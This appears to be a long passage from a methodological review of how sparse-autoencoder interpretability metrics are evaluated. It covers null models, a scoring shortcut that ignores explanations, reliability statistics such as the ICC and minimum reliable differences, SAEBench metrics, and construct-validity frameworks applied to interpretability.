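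The frozen decoder is also a weak null model, because its encoder learns freely and the automated and probing scores depend only on when the latents are active. The frozen encoder is a fairer test of those two scores, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. The automated score therefore distinguished the trained SAE from the most relevant null model.

The editing score has the opposite problem, because its lowest meaningful value is about 0.5. It averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. On the other two layers, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and one frozen decoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, so the metric could hardly rank any SAEs there.

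Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs", and the evidence supports that narrower claim. It also suggests caution about small gaps in scores. Severely restricting the decoder lowered the automated score by about 0.03, ten times the gap between the best two types of SAE in the comparison by Jin and colleagues, although the two studies used different models and scoring procedures.

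### A rule that never reads the explanation

A null model can also test the scoring procedure. An automated score is supposed to depend on the written explanation, so a rule that ignores the explanation should do no better than guessing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found simple rules of this kind that did much better than guessing.

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores descriptions and scores for SAE latents. Chen took 500 random latents, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs between them, from an SAE for GPT-2 small. The passages in which a latent is active are mostly 17 tokens long and centred on its strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The marks in these passages nearly always include that token. In the inactive passages, a program places the marks in the same few positions, which almost never include the ninth.

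A rule can therefore answer "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, without reading the passage or the explanation. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring.

The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the website's code and had to infer which version was used. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those marks are placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880, no longer clearly better than that of the language models. That is roughly the expected result, since inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average, and that many random marks would include the middle token of 17 about 21% of the time.

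A second rule avoids this uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks. Active passages have 1.9 marks on average, about half as many as inactive ones, and the rule reached 0.969.

Other data have different cues. For 12 latents from Gemma 2 2B, the passages are longer and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552, but counting marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. In the data that Bills and colleagues released for simulation scoring, the five passages that activate each neuron most come first in the file. Predicting activity throughout those five gives a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. However, Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages.

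### The most that such a rule can score

Chen also proves a limit on the accuracy of any rule that reads only the marks. Let P₊(s) be the share of active passages with a particular pattern of marks s, and P₋(s) the share of inactive passages with that pattern. Suppose a rule answers "yes" to pattern s with probability g(s). It is right on Σ g(s)P₊(s) of the active passages and on 1 − Σ g(s)P₋(s) of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is

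BA = ½ [1 + Σ g(s)(P₊(s) − P₋(s))].

Since g(s) must be between 0 and 1, the best rule answers "yes" to every pattern that is more common among active passages and "no" to the rest. The sum then contains only the positive differences. Because P₊ and P₋ both add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones add up to half the total of the absolute differences. This quantity is the total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |P₊(s) − P₋(s)|, so

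BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV).

Suppose a rule can see only the number of marks, and passages have one, two or four.

| Number of marks | Active passages | Inactive passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | +50 |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | +30 |
| 4 | 10% | 90% | −80 |

TV is 0.8, so the limit is ½(1 + 0.8) = 0.9. A rule that answers "yes" to one or two marks reaches this limit because it is right on 90% of each kind of passage.

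By the same bound, an accuracy of 0.979 implies a TV of at least 0.958, so the marks on active and inactive passages in the rebuilt data hardly overlap. If researchers drew the marks for inactive passages from the same distribution as those for active ones, TV would be 0 and every rule of this kind would score exactly 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a data set that uses it.

### Whether the shortcut changes the ranking

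The language models may not have used the shortcut. For the first 50 latents on the site, Chen looked at the few passages where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three language models. Each model accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages with no mark in the centre and rejected all five inactive passages with one. The models therefore rarely followed the centre cue, although it is less clear whether they used the number of marks. Heap and colleagues' noise control offers some further reassurance. If the marks in their passages carried a similar cue, a language model that relied on it should have scored well on the control too.

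Chen then removed the position cue by cutting 64-token passages from ordinary web text, with the latent's peak at a random place. The simulation test used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, as the scorer. Over 49 latents, Jev's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right explanation, and 0.013 when it had another latent's. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 with the right explanation and 0.019 with the wrong one. Automated scorers can therefore use explanations, but on the stored passages both models scored lower than a rule that predicts activity only at the centre.

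For 44 of the 49 latents, Jev scored higher on the stored passages than on the new ones. The new passages were also longer and included a larger share of random text, so the cue may not explain the whole difference. The latents ranked similarly on both sets (Spearman correlation 0.732). Scores on the stored passages correlated less with the centre rule's scores (0.512). By a standard Chen set in advance, there was no evidence that the cue changes how the latents rank.

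This test could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen ran it on made-up scores that mixed the cue with the clean ranking, it detected harm only once the cue's weight reached 0.6. The test also compared latents only within one SAE. Comparing models depends on their average scores, and Chen did not test whether the cues distort those averages. The cues could do so, because the number of marks depends on how many tokens activate a latent, which may differ between models even when their explanations are equally good.

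### Choosing a null model

Different null models test different claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several besides randomising the whole network: resetting a single block of layers, rotating a layer's activations at random, and using a network from partway through training. Network Dissection passes the rotation test, because its score fell sharply when Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer. This shows that the score depends on the individual units, but not that it depends on training.

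A comparison between two models requires a random copy of each, because Heap and colleagues found that larger random networks score higher. One copy of each may not be enough. If a researcher scores N random copies of a model and b of them score at least as well as the trained model, the usual p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 copies. Each copy also needs its own SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours to train on one processor.

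Some null models take much less computation. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every similarity score for two SAEs with the score for random sets of patterns. In some SAEs trained with limited computation, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving, but the similarity between SAEs trained from different random seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level. Researchers can also save an SAE at several points in its training and check that its score improves. Chanin applied this check and two others to a standard set of SAE metrics and concluded that researchers should stop using two of the metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal.

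## How much of the disagreement is noise?

Two metrics can rank the same models differently by chance. When scores vary from one measurement to the next, rankings can too, so even two metrics of exactly the same property will sometimes disagree. These reversals are not evidence about the models, and more measurement would remove them. To find out how common they are, researchers have to repeat the measurements and see how much the scores vary.

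### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares how much items differ from one another with how much one item's score varies when someone measures it again:

ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if each item gets the same score every time, and about 0 if repeated scores for one item differ as much as scores for different items. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the ICC for human ratings and describes the single-rater version as the expected correlation between two raters.

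Suppose a researcher scores four latents on one random sample of text and then on another. In case 1, each latent's second score is close to its first. In case 2, the four second scores are the same as in case 1, but they belong to different latents.

| Latent | First sample | Second sample, case 1 | Second sample, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
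| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In case 1, each latent's two scores differ by 0.2, so the within-item variance is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. The latents' average scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which have a variance of 0.067. Averaging two scores halves the noise variance, so 0.02/2 = 0.01 of that is noise, and the between-item variance is 0.067 − 0.01 = 0.057. The ICC is 0.057/(0.057 + 0.02) = 0.74.

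In case 2, the within-item variance is 0.10, and the variance of the latents' averages is only 0.013. Subtracting half of 0.10 from 0.013 gives an estimate of −0.037 for the true variance between latents, and the ICC is −0.58. A true variance can't be negative, so an estimate below zero usually means that the data show no stable differences between the latents. Someone who looked only at the column averages would miss this problem, because they are all 0.5.

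By a common convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging n measurements raises the reliability to n × ICC/(1 + (n − 1) × ICC), so a score with an ICC of 0.35 reaches 0.73 with five measurements.

### Corpus, draw, explainer and wording

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far automated interpretability scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored between 100 and 267 latents per condition. The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and a graded version of purity, which measures whether the passages that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that fit its description. They changed one thing at a time:

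- the corpus, which was the Pile (the text used to train the SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- the random draw, with five samples of ten passages from the 100 that activate the latent most
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description.

The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
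|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when the description was paraphrased, which is reassuring because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even under paraphrase. All four scores were unreliable from one random draw to the next. One Pythia latent received nearly the same description in all five draws and a detection score of 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The test passages, rather than the description, must have caused most of that range.

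An ICC can be low even without much noise if the scores differ little from one another. Within each draw, the detection scores of different latents had a standard deviation of only about 0.05, so there was little real variation between latents. Bunched scores also lowered the correlation between people and GPT-5-mini in the study by Jin and colleagues.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the experiment doesn't measure differences between scorers. These may be smaller. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the old and new scores correlated at more than 0.81 for every type of SAE, although the two models are closely related.

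### Steady averages and changing top tens

van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each choice and how much from the SAE's architecture. They compared three architectures. A standard SAE has a penalty for active latents, a BatchTopK SAE keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, and a Matryoshka SAE is a nested version whose first few thousand latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest. Architecture accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus and at most 3% in the other seven combinations of model and score. The random draw accounted for 47% to 63% of the variance in simulation and purity, and the corpus for 46% to 60% in detection.

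These figures are a strong reason not to compare scores from papers that used different procedures. They matter less when one researcher scores two SAEs in the same way. If each latent's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 250 latents has a standard error of about 0.02. Averaging does not remove a shift that affects all the latents together.

van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions. That is true of detection, where Pythia's average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. It isn't true of simulation across random draws, where Pythia's average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, far more than chance could produce with so many latents. Apertus had almost the same pattern, with the third draw highest and the fifth lowest in both models. Something about the way the draws were made probably shifted all the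 scores together, in which case the experiment overstates the noise that other researchers would meet from random sampling alone.

The highest-scoring latents also changed, which a shared shift can't explain. Van der Ben and colleagues took the top ten latents under each condition and, for each pair of lists, divided the number of latents in both by the number in either. They then divided this overlap by its approximate value for random lists, k/(2N − k) for the top k of N latents. With 240 latents, the random value is 10/470 = 0.021. Two lists that share one latent have an overlap of 1/19 = 0.053, or 2.5 times the random value, and identical lists have an overlap of 1, or 47 times the random value.

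For Pythia's simulation scores, the overlap between draws was 0.82 times the random value, or one shared latent for every three pairs of lists. The overlap between paraphrases was 28 times the random value. A researcher who used simulation scores to pick the ten most interpretable latents would get almost entirely different latents with each draw.

### Corpus effects that may be real

Random draws are interchangeable, so any difference between them is noise, but a difference between corpora can reflect what a latent responds to. A latent that responds to program code should score well on GitHub and badly on Wikipedia, and averaging the two scores would hide this. The descriptions of one Pythia latent were about bacteria and disease on ordinary text and about computer viruses on code. Their simulation scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, and both descriptions could be right.

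The corpus also affects which latents get a score. Of the 258 Pythia latents that were active in the Pile sample, 215 were active in the Wikipedia sample.

van der Ben and colleagues accept that some corpus effects may be real, but point out that reliability was poor even between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. This is a good reason to suspect noise. Their design can't say how much, because each new corpus also brought a new set of passages, and changing the passages within one corpus was enough to make the scores unreliable. Several draws from each corpus would settle the question. If latents' scores differ more between corpora than between draws from the same corpus, the extra difference belongs to the corpora.

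### Architecture effects that change direction

With the procedure held fixed, the ranking of the architectures depended on the score. On Apertus, BatchTopK had the lowest average simulation score (0.508, compared with 0.675 for Matryoshka and 0.637 for standard) but the highest average detection score (0.700, compared with 0.619 for Matryoshka and 0.618 for standard). On Pythia, Matryoshka came last on simulation and first on detection.

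The Apertus reversal probably isn't due to chance in which latents were selected. Even with 100 latents per SAE, the smallest number in the study, the gaps between BatchTopK and Matryoshka would be more than three standard errors for simulation and about five for detection. But architecture may still not be the cause, because the SAEs also differed in sparsity. Based on the reported sparsity, the standard SAE for Apertus had about 4,000 latents active at a time and the BatchTopK SAE about 160. The comparison also used only one setting of the procedure, so nobody knows whether the order would be the same under another.

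### Eight metrics in one benchmark

Automated scores are only one way to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which has become the standard benchmark, applies eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs with seven architectures.

| Metric | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text |
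| Automated interpretability | Test whether a language model can use a latent's description to predict where it is active |
| Sparse probing | Find the few latents most closely tied to a label, such as a topic, and train a simple classifier on them |
| Feature absorption | Look for gaps in general latents, such as a latent for words starting with S that misses "short" |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents tied to hazardous biology and check that only that knowledge suffers |
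| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete the latents tied to a misleading cue and measure how far a biased classifier recovers |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the latents most important for one category and compare the damage to its classifier with the damage to others |
| RAVEL | Swap latents to change one fact about a subject and check that other facts stay the same |

To illustrate SCR, suppose a classifier is trained to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It will partly rely on gender, so it might classify only 60% of a balanced set of biographies correctly, while a classifier trained on balanced data would classify 90% correctly. If deleting the ten latents most associated with gender raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75%, SCR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5.

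The metrics ranked the architectures differently. Among SAEs with fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka was fifth of seven, but Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved the automated score and loss recovered, but made absorption worse and lowered SCR for most architectures. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the metrics into one score because users have different priorities and some metrics are noisier than others.

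Every metric also had to be deterministic, so that anyone who ran it with the same random seed would get the same number. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it hides the noise, since a different seed could give a different number.

### The minimum reliable difference

Chanin measured this hidden noise by running six evaluations five times each on a single SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a new seed each time. The SAE never changed, so all the variation came from the metrics. One of the six was sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five.

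From the standard deviation s of the five scores, we can work out how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. If each SAE's score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s known exactly, a gap would need to exceed 1.96 of these to be significant at the 95% level. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom applies, and 1.96 becomes 2.776:

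minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

For the automated score, s is 0.004 and the minimum reliable difference is about 0.016.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
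| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The combined RAVEL score is much steadier than its two parts. The parts seem to move in opposite directions, presumably because edits that change the target fact more often also change other facts more often.

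The best two types of SAE in the comparison by Jin and colleagues differed by 0.003 on the automated score, a fifth of the minimum. Their scores were probably noisier than Chanin's as well, because they used 128 latents per SAE and he used 1,000. Repeated runs would lower the threshold. By Chanin's formula it falls to about 2.3s if a researcher averages three runs per SAE and 1.5s with five, or 0.009 and 0.006 for the automated score. (The audit itself gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from the formula.)

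This threshold covers only the noise from rerunning a metric. Retraining the same kind of SAE produces a different SAE. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. A claim that one architecture is better than another has to allow for this variation too.

### Agreement on different and similar autoencoders

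Chanin next trained two sets of four SAEs. The first set deliberately mixed BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with either 50 or 100 latents active at a time. The second set was all Matryoshka SAEs, differing only in how many nested levels each training step used. The average rank correlations between metrics given earlier come from these sets, 0.44 for the varied set and 0.08 for the similar one.

Noise could produce this contrast even if all the metrics measured the same property. When two metrics measure one property with independent noise, the highest correlation to expect between them is roughly

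r_max ≈ √(reliability of A × reliability of B),

a formula that *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses to set a ceiling on the agreement between models and people. Suppose both metrics have noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the true quality of the SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.9, each metric's reliability is 0.81/(0.81 + 1) = 0.45, and the ceiling is also 0.45. If the SAEs are a third as different, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability and the ceiling both fall to 0.09/1.09 = 0.08. The metrics have not become any worse, but there is less for them to detect.

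The second set allows a more direct check, because Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and scored it at several points in training. The choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Pure noise would produce a share that large less than once in 1,000 tries. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were two versions of sae-probes and the combined RAVEL score. For the automated score, the variant accounted for 16% of the variance, the training seed for 11% and the point in training for 72%. For sparse probing with one latent, the seed alone accounted for 71% and the variant for 5%.

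Nine of the 34 scores picked a different best variant under each of the three seeds. If the winners were chosen at random from the four variants, all three would differ 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin therefore treats the count as an illustration, not as separate evidence.

Some of the disagreement may be real. Under all three seeds, the variant with one level had the best reconstruction error, while the variant with two levels scored best on sae-probes with five latents. If a metric ranked the variants at random, the same one would come first under all three seeds only one time in 16.

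The figures of 0.44 and 0.08 are rough, because each comes from four SAEs and many of the metrics are the same procedure at different settings. Still, they fit the rest of the audit, in which most metrics could distinguish very different SAEs but not the slightly different ones that researchers usually want to compare.

### Errors that repetition would not fix

Noise can't explain everything the audit found. To test validity, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 latents. He could then compare every metric with the true quality of an SAE, measured by how closely its latents' patterns matched the known features. (The automated score and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so he could not test them this way.)

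Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs had room to learn. TPP's correlation was −0.03 with ten latents deleted. SCR's was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500. Across 35 SAEs, a correlation that far below zero would very rarely occur by chance. Chanin built a perfect reference SAE from the known features, and even with ten latents, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

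One possible reason is that SCR deletes a fixed number of latents. If it deletes ten and a perfect SAE stores gender in one, the other nine deletions can only remove information the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads gender over ten latents would lose nothing else. Chanin did not test this explanation.

SCR and TPP also failed on real activations. TPP fell during training for all four SAEs in the varied set when 50 or more latents were deleted, including the 500 mentioned earlier, although it rose for all four when ten or fewer were deleted. SCR with ten latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of them, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the whole run, which is three times the minimum reliable difference. Reconstruction, sparse probing and the automated score all improved over the same period. Averaging more runs of SCR would reduce the noise but would not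 correct the wrong trend.

This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they did best. Their lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL doesn't depend on SCR or TPP.

Two metrics can also disagree consistently when both work. Chanin shuffled the patterns that an SAE's latents add to the reconstruction, so each latent was active on the same text as before but had the wrong effect. The automated score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing went from 0.858 to 0.857, but the combined RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Giving the SAE random weights lowered all three scores. Only RAVEL tests both when a latent is active and what it does, so rerunning the metrics would not remove their disagreement about the shuffled SAE.

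### A test for real disagreement

van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for automated scores. A researcher repeats the scoring with several random draws and treats the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between top lists is less than twice the random value. The second threshold is lenient, because two top tens drawn from 240 latents pass it with a single latent in common. The check also covers one metric at a time, so a disagreement between two metrics needs some further steps:

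1. Repeat every step that the claim is meant to hold across. For a claim about two particular SAEs, running the metrics again is enough. For a claim about two architectures, the researcher also has to train each one several times.
2. With two SAEs, check that each metric's gap exceeds its minimum reliable difference and that the gaps point in opposite directions.
3. With a longer list, compare the observed correlation with the ceiling. If two metrics have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the ceiling is √0.4 = 0.63. Noise could then account for an observed correlation of 0.6, but not easily for one of 0.1 across many SAEs. If either reliability is close to zero, so is the ceiling, and the data can't settle the matter.
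4. If the disagreement survives, try both metrics on cases with a known answer, such as a perfect reference, in case one of them is invalid.

Chanin's repeated runs let us apply the second step to two public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Score | SAE with 65,000 latents | SAE with 16,000 latents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.820 | +0.019 |
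| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.871 | −0.019 |

The standard deviations are all 0.003 or 0.004, so with five evaluation runs per SAE the minimum reliable difference is about 0.006. Both gaps are three times that size, so the larger SAE would still score higher on one metric and lower on the other if the evaluations were repeated. A likely cause is that a larger SAE splits a concept among more specific latents, which are easier to describe individually but cover less of the concept in any group of five. Each SAE comes from a single training run, though, so the result is established only for these two SAEs, not for large and small SAEs in general.

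## What does the disagreement show about interpretability as a property?

Some rankings conflict even after researchers have averaged out the noise, as with the two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. More measurement won't resolve such a conflict, so it may reveal something about interpretability itself. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and condensed them into 41. The metrics' documentation seldom helps explain why they conflict. According to *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which lists problems that recur across eleven surveys, researchers often introduce a metric without naming the property it is meant to measure, and they rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.

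There are at least four ways to read the disagreement, and each predicts a different pattern of scores.

| Reading | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| One property, measured badly | Without noise and invalid metrics, the remaining metrics agree, even if their procedures differ greatly |
| One requirement that each use must specify further | Metrics disagree even without noise, but agree once they test the same claim under the same conditions |
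| Several properties under one name | Metrics form groups that agree internally, and the groups stay the same when the measuring procedure changes |
| No stable property | Rankings depend on incidental choices, such as the sample of text, and predict nothing outside the test |

### One property or none

Some of the evidence is consistent with interpretability being a single property that some metrics measure badly. People and Claude largely agreed about which latents were easy in the intruder test, and two of the SAE metrics that conflicted with the others also failed on artificial data with known features. Discarding bad metrics would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but not the reversals in the toy examples, such as the four-feature model with three different winners, where each metric computes exactly what its formula specifies.

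We can also test this reading with numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the latent factor model, in which a hidden property F contributes to every score:

scoreᵢ = λᵢF + errorᵢ.

If the property F and all the scores have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, λᵢ is the correlation between score i and F, and scores i and j correlate at λᵢλⱼ. Paulo and colleagues found that surprisal scores correlated at 0.34 with human ratings of descriptions, embedding scores correlated at 0.32 with those ratings, and the two scores correlated at 0.79 with each other. If one property accounted for all these correlations, λ² for the human ratings would be 0.34 × 0.32/0.79 = 0.138, so λ would be 0.37. But fuzzing scores correlated at 0.69 with the human ratings, so λ for fuzzing would have to be 0.69/0.37 = 1.86, and a correlation can't exceed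 1. Surprisal and embedding scores must therefore share something besides the property that people were rating.

Most of the evidence that interpretability is not a stable property comes from comparisons between similar items. The ten latents with the best simulation scores changed almost completely from one random draw to the next, and SAE metrics hardly agreed about close variants of one design. Fuzzing scores also failed to separate the largest Pythia model from its random versions. Yet many larger differences are stable. Decision trees were easier than small neural networks on both of Slack and colleagues' tasks, and a rotation removed most of the concepts that Network Dissection could detect. If the scores did not reflect any stable property, these differences should have been as unstable as the small ones.

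### Scores that share a method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, studied a similar problem in psychological testing. A test's score depends on both the property it measures and the method it uses, such as a questionnaire. Two tests can therefore agree because they measure the same property or because they use the same method. To tell which, a researcher has to measure at least two properties by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

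In this invented example, a researcher compares four models on two properties. Nameability is how easily someone can tell what a model's latents respond to, and controllability is how reliably changing a latent changes the output. A language model acting as judge reads some examples and gives each model a mark out of ten for each property. The researcher also tests nameability directly by counting how many of ten predictions about new text are correct, and controllability by counting how many of ten edits succeed.

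| Model | Nameability, judge | Controllability, judge | Nameability, test | Controllability, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The judge's marks equal the test results plus a bias: three extra points for A and D, and three fewer for B and C. The bias might arise because the latents in A and D respond to more familiar words. The correlations between the four columns are:

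| | Nameability, judge | Controllability, judge | Nameability, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, judge | 0.90 | | |
| Nameability, test | 0.32 | 0 | |
| Controllability, test | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

The direct tests show that the two properties are unrelated in these models, and the 0.90 correlation in the judge's marks comes entirely from the judge's bias. Someone who had only those marks might conclude that both properties are aspects of one underlying interpretability.

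Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements for such a table. First, two measures of the same property by different methods should correlate substantially. Second, they should correlate more than measures that share neither property nor method. Third, they should ideally correlate more than measures of different properties by the same method. Fourth, the relations between the properties should look the same under every method. In the example, 0.32 is modest but above 0, so the first two requirements are more or less met. The third fails because the judge's marks for different properties correlate at 0.90, which is higher than 0.32. The fourth fails because the test results for those properties correlate at 0.

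Real data can show a similar pattern. In a 1934 study whose results Campbell and Fiske reprinted, classmates rated schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but the ratings of each trait correlated with test scores for the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16.

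Language-model judges may have a similar effect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, it tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. When formats were divided only into language-model judges and everything else, the coefficient was 0.53 for shared format and −0.06 for shared concept. Concept and format overlapped somewhat, so the estimate depends heavily on benchmarks that break the pattern. One of these, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, ranked the models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the refusal benchmarks that used a judge.

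Agreement between interpretability scores from the same judge is weak evidence that they measure the same property. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a language model rated explanations on eight qualities, and its ratings for faithfulness and transparency were closely associated. The two qualities may really occur together, or both ratings may reflect the model's overall assessment of each explanation.

Studies of people's ratings have the same difficulty. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) found one overarching factor behind people's answers about their experience of explanations, but every answer came from the same questionnaire, and a shared method tends to make ratings agree. Separate factors despite a shared method are therefore better evidence of separate properties. *Predicting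 Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found three such factors among seven ratings, with trust mainly on the first and understandability on the second. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) analysed human and automatic scores together. All the human ratings of explanations fell on one factor and two measures of length on another, while the official leaderboard metric shared no factor with any human rating. This separation between human and automatic scores could reflect different properties or just different methods.

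Colin and colleagues' comparison of six vision transformers allows a rough check of their human scores. Across the models, scores for pointing to where a latent is active have rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.83 with the two scores for descriptions. People's confidence in the describing task has correlations of only 0.26 and −0.20 with those same two scores. Measures of recognition therefore agree better across tasks than recognition and confidence agree within one task, which meets Campbell and Fiske's third requirement. This suggests that how recognisable a model's features are may be a real and fairly narrow property, but the evidence is tentative because, with six models, even a rank correlation of 0.83 is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

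The case for further properties is strongest where the method stayed the same and the ranking still changed. In the apartment experiments, people gave all their price estimates in the same format. The presentation that most helped them predict the model still left them worse at correcting its mistake than people who saw a black box. When Chanin shuffled the patterns that an SAE's latents add to the reconstruction, the automated score stayed the same and the RAVEL score collapsed. Predicting a model, catching its errors, recognising its features and controlling it seem to be different things, although some may be related.

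A combined score can be meaningful even when its components correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds five signs that need not correlate. A combined interpretability score could be similar, but someone would have to justify its components and their weights.

### A network of expected relations

Correlations can show that two scores have something in common without identifying it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this system of relations a nomological network. Validating a test means checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts.

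In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims. We would expect this whole pattern if the test measured anxiety, but not if it measured ambition.

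Researchers have not agreed on how interpretability should relate to other properties, but the uses they propose for it imply some relations that we can check against the results already described.

| Expected relation | Result |
|---|---|
| A trained model scores higher than a random copy | True of fuzzing scores in the smallest Pythia models, but not the largest |
| People predict a model better when they can see how it works | True for two features; false for eight |
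| They also correct more of its mistakes | False when the unusual apartment had no warning |
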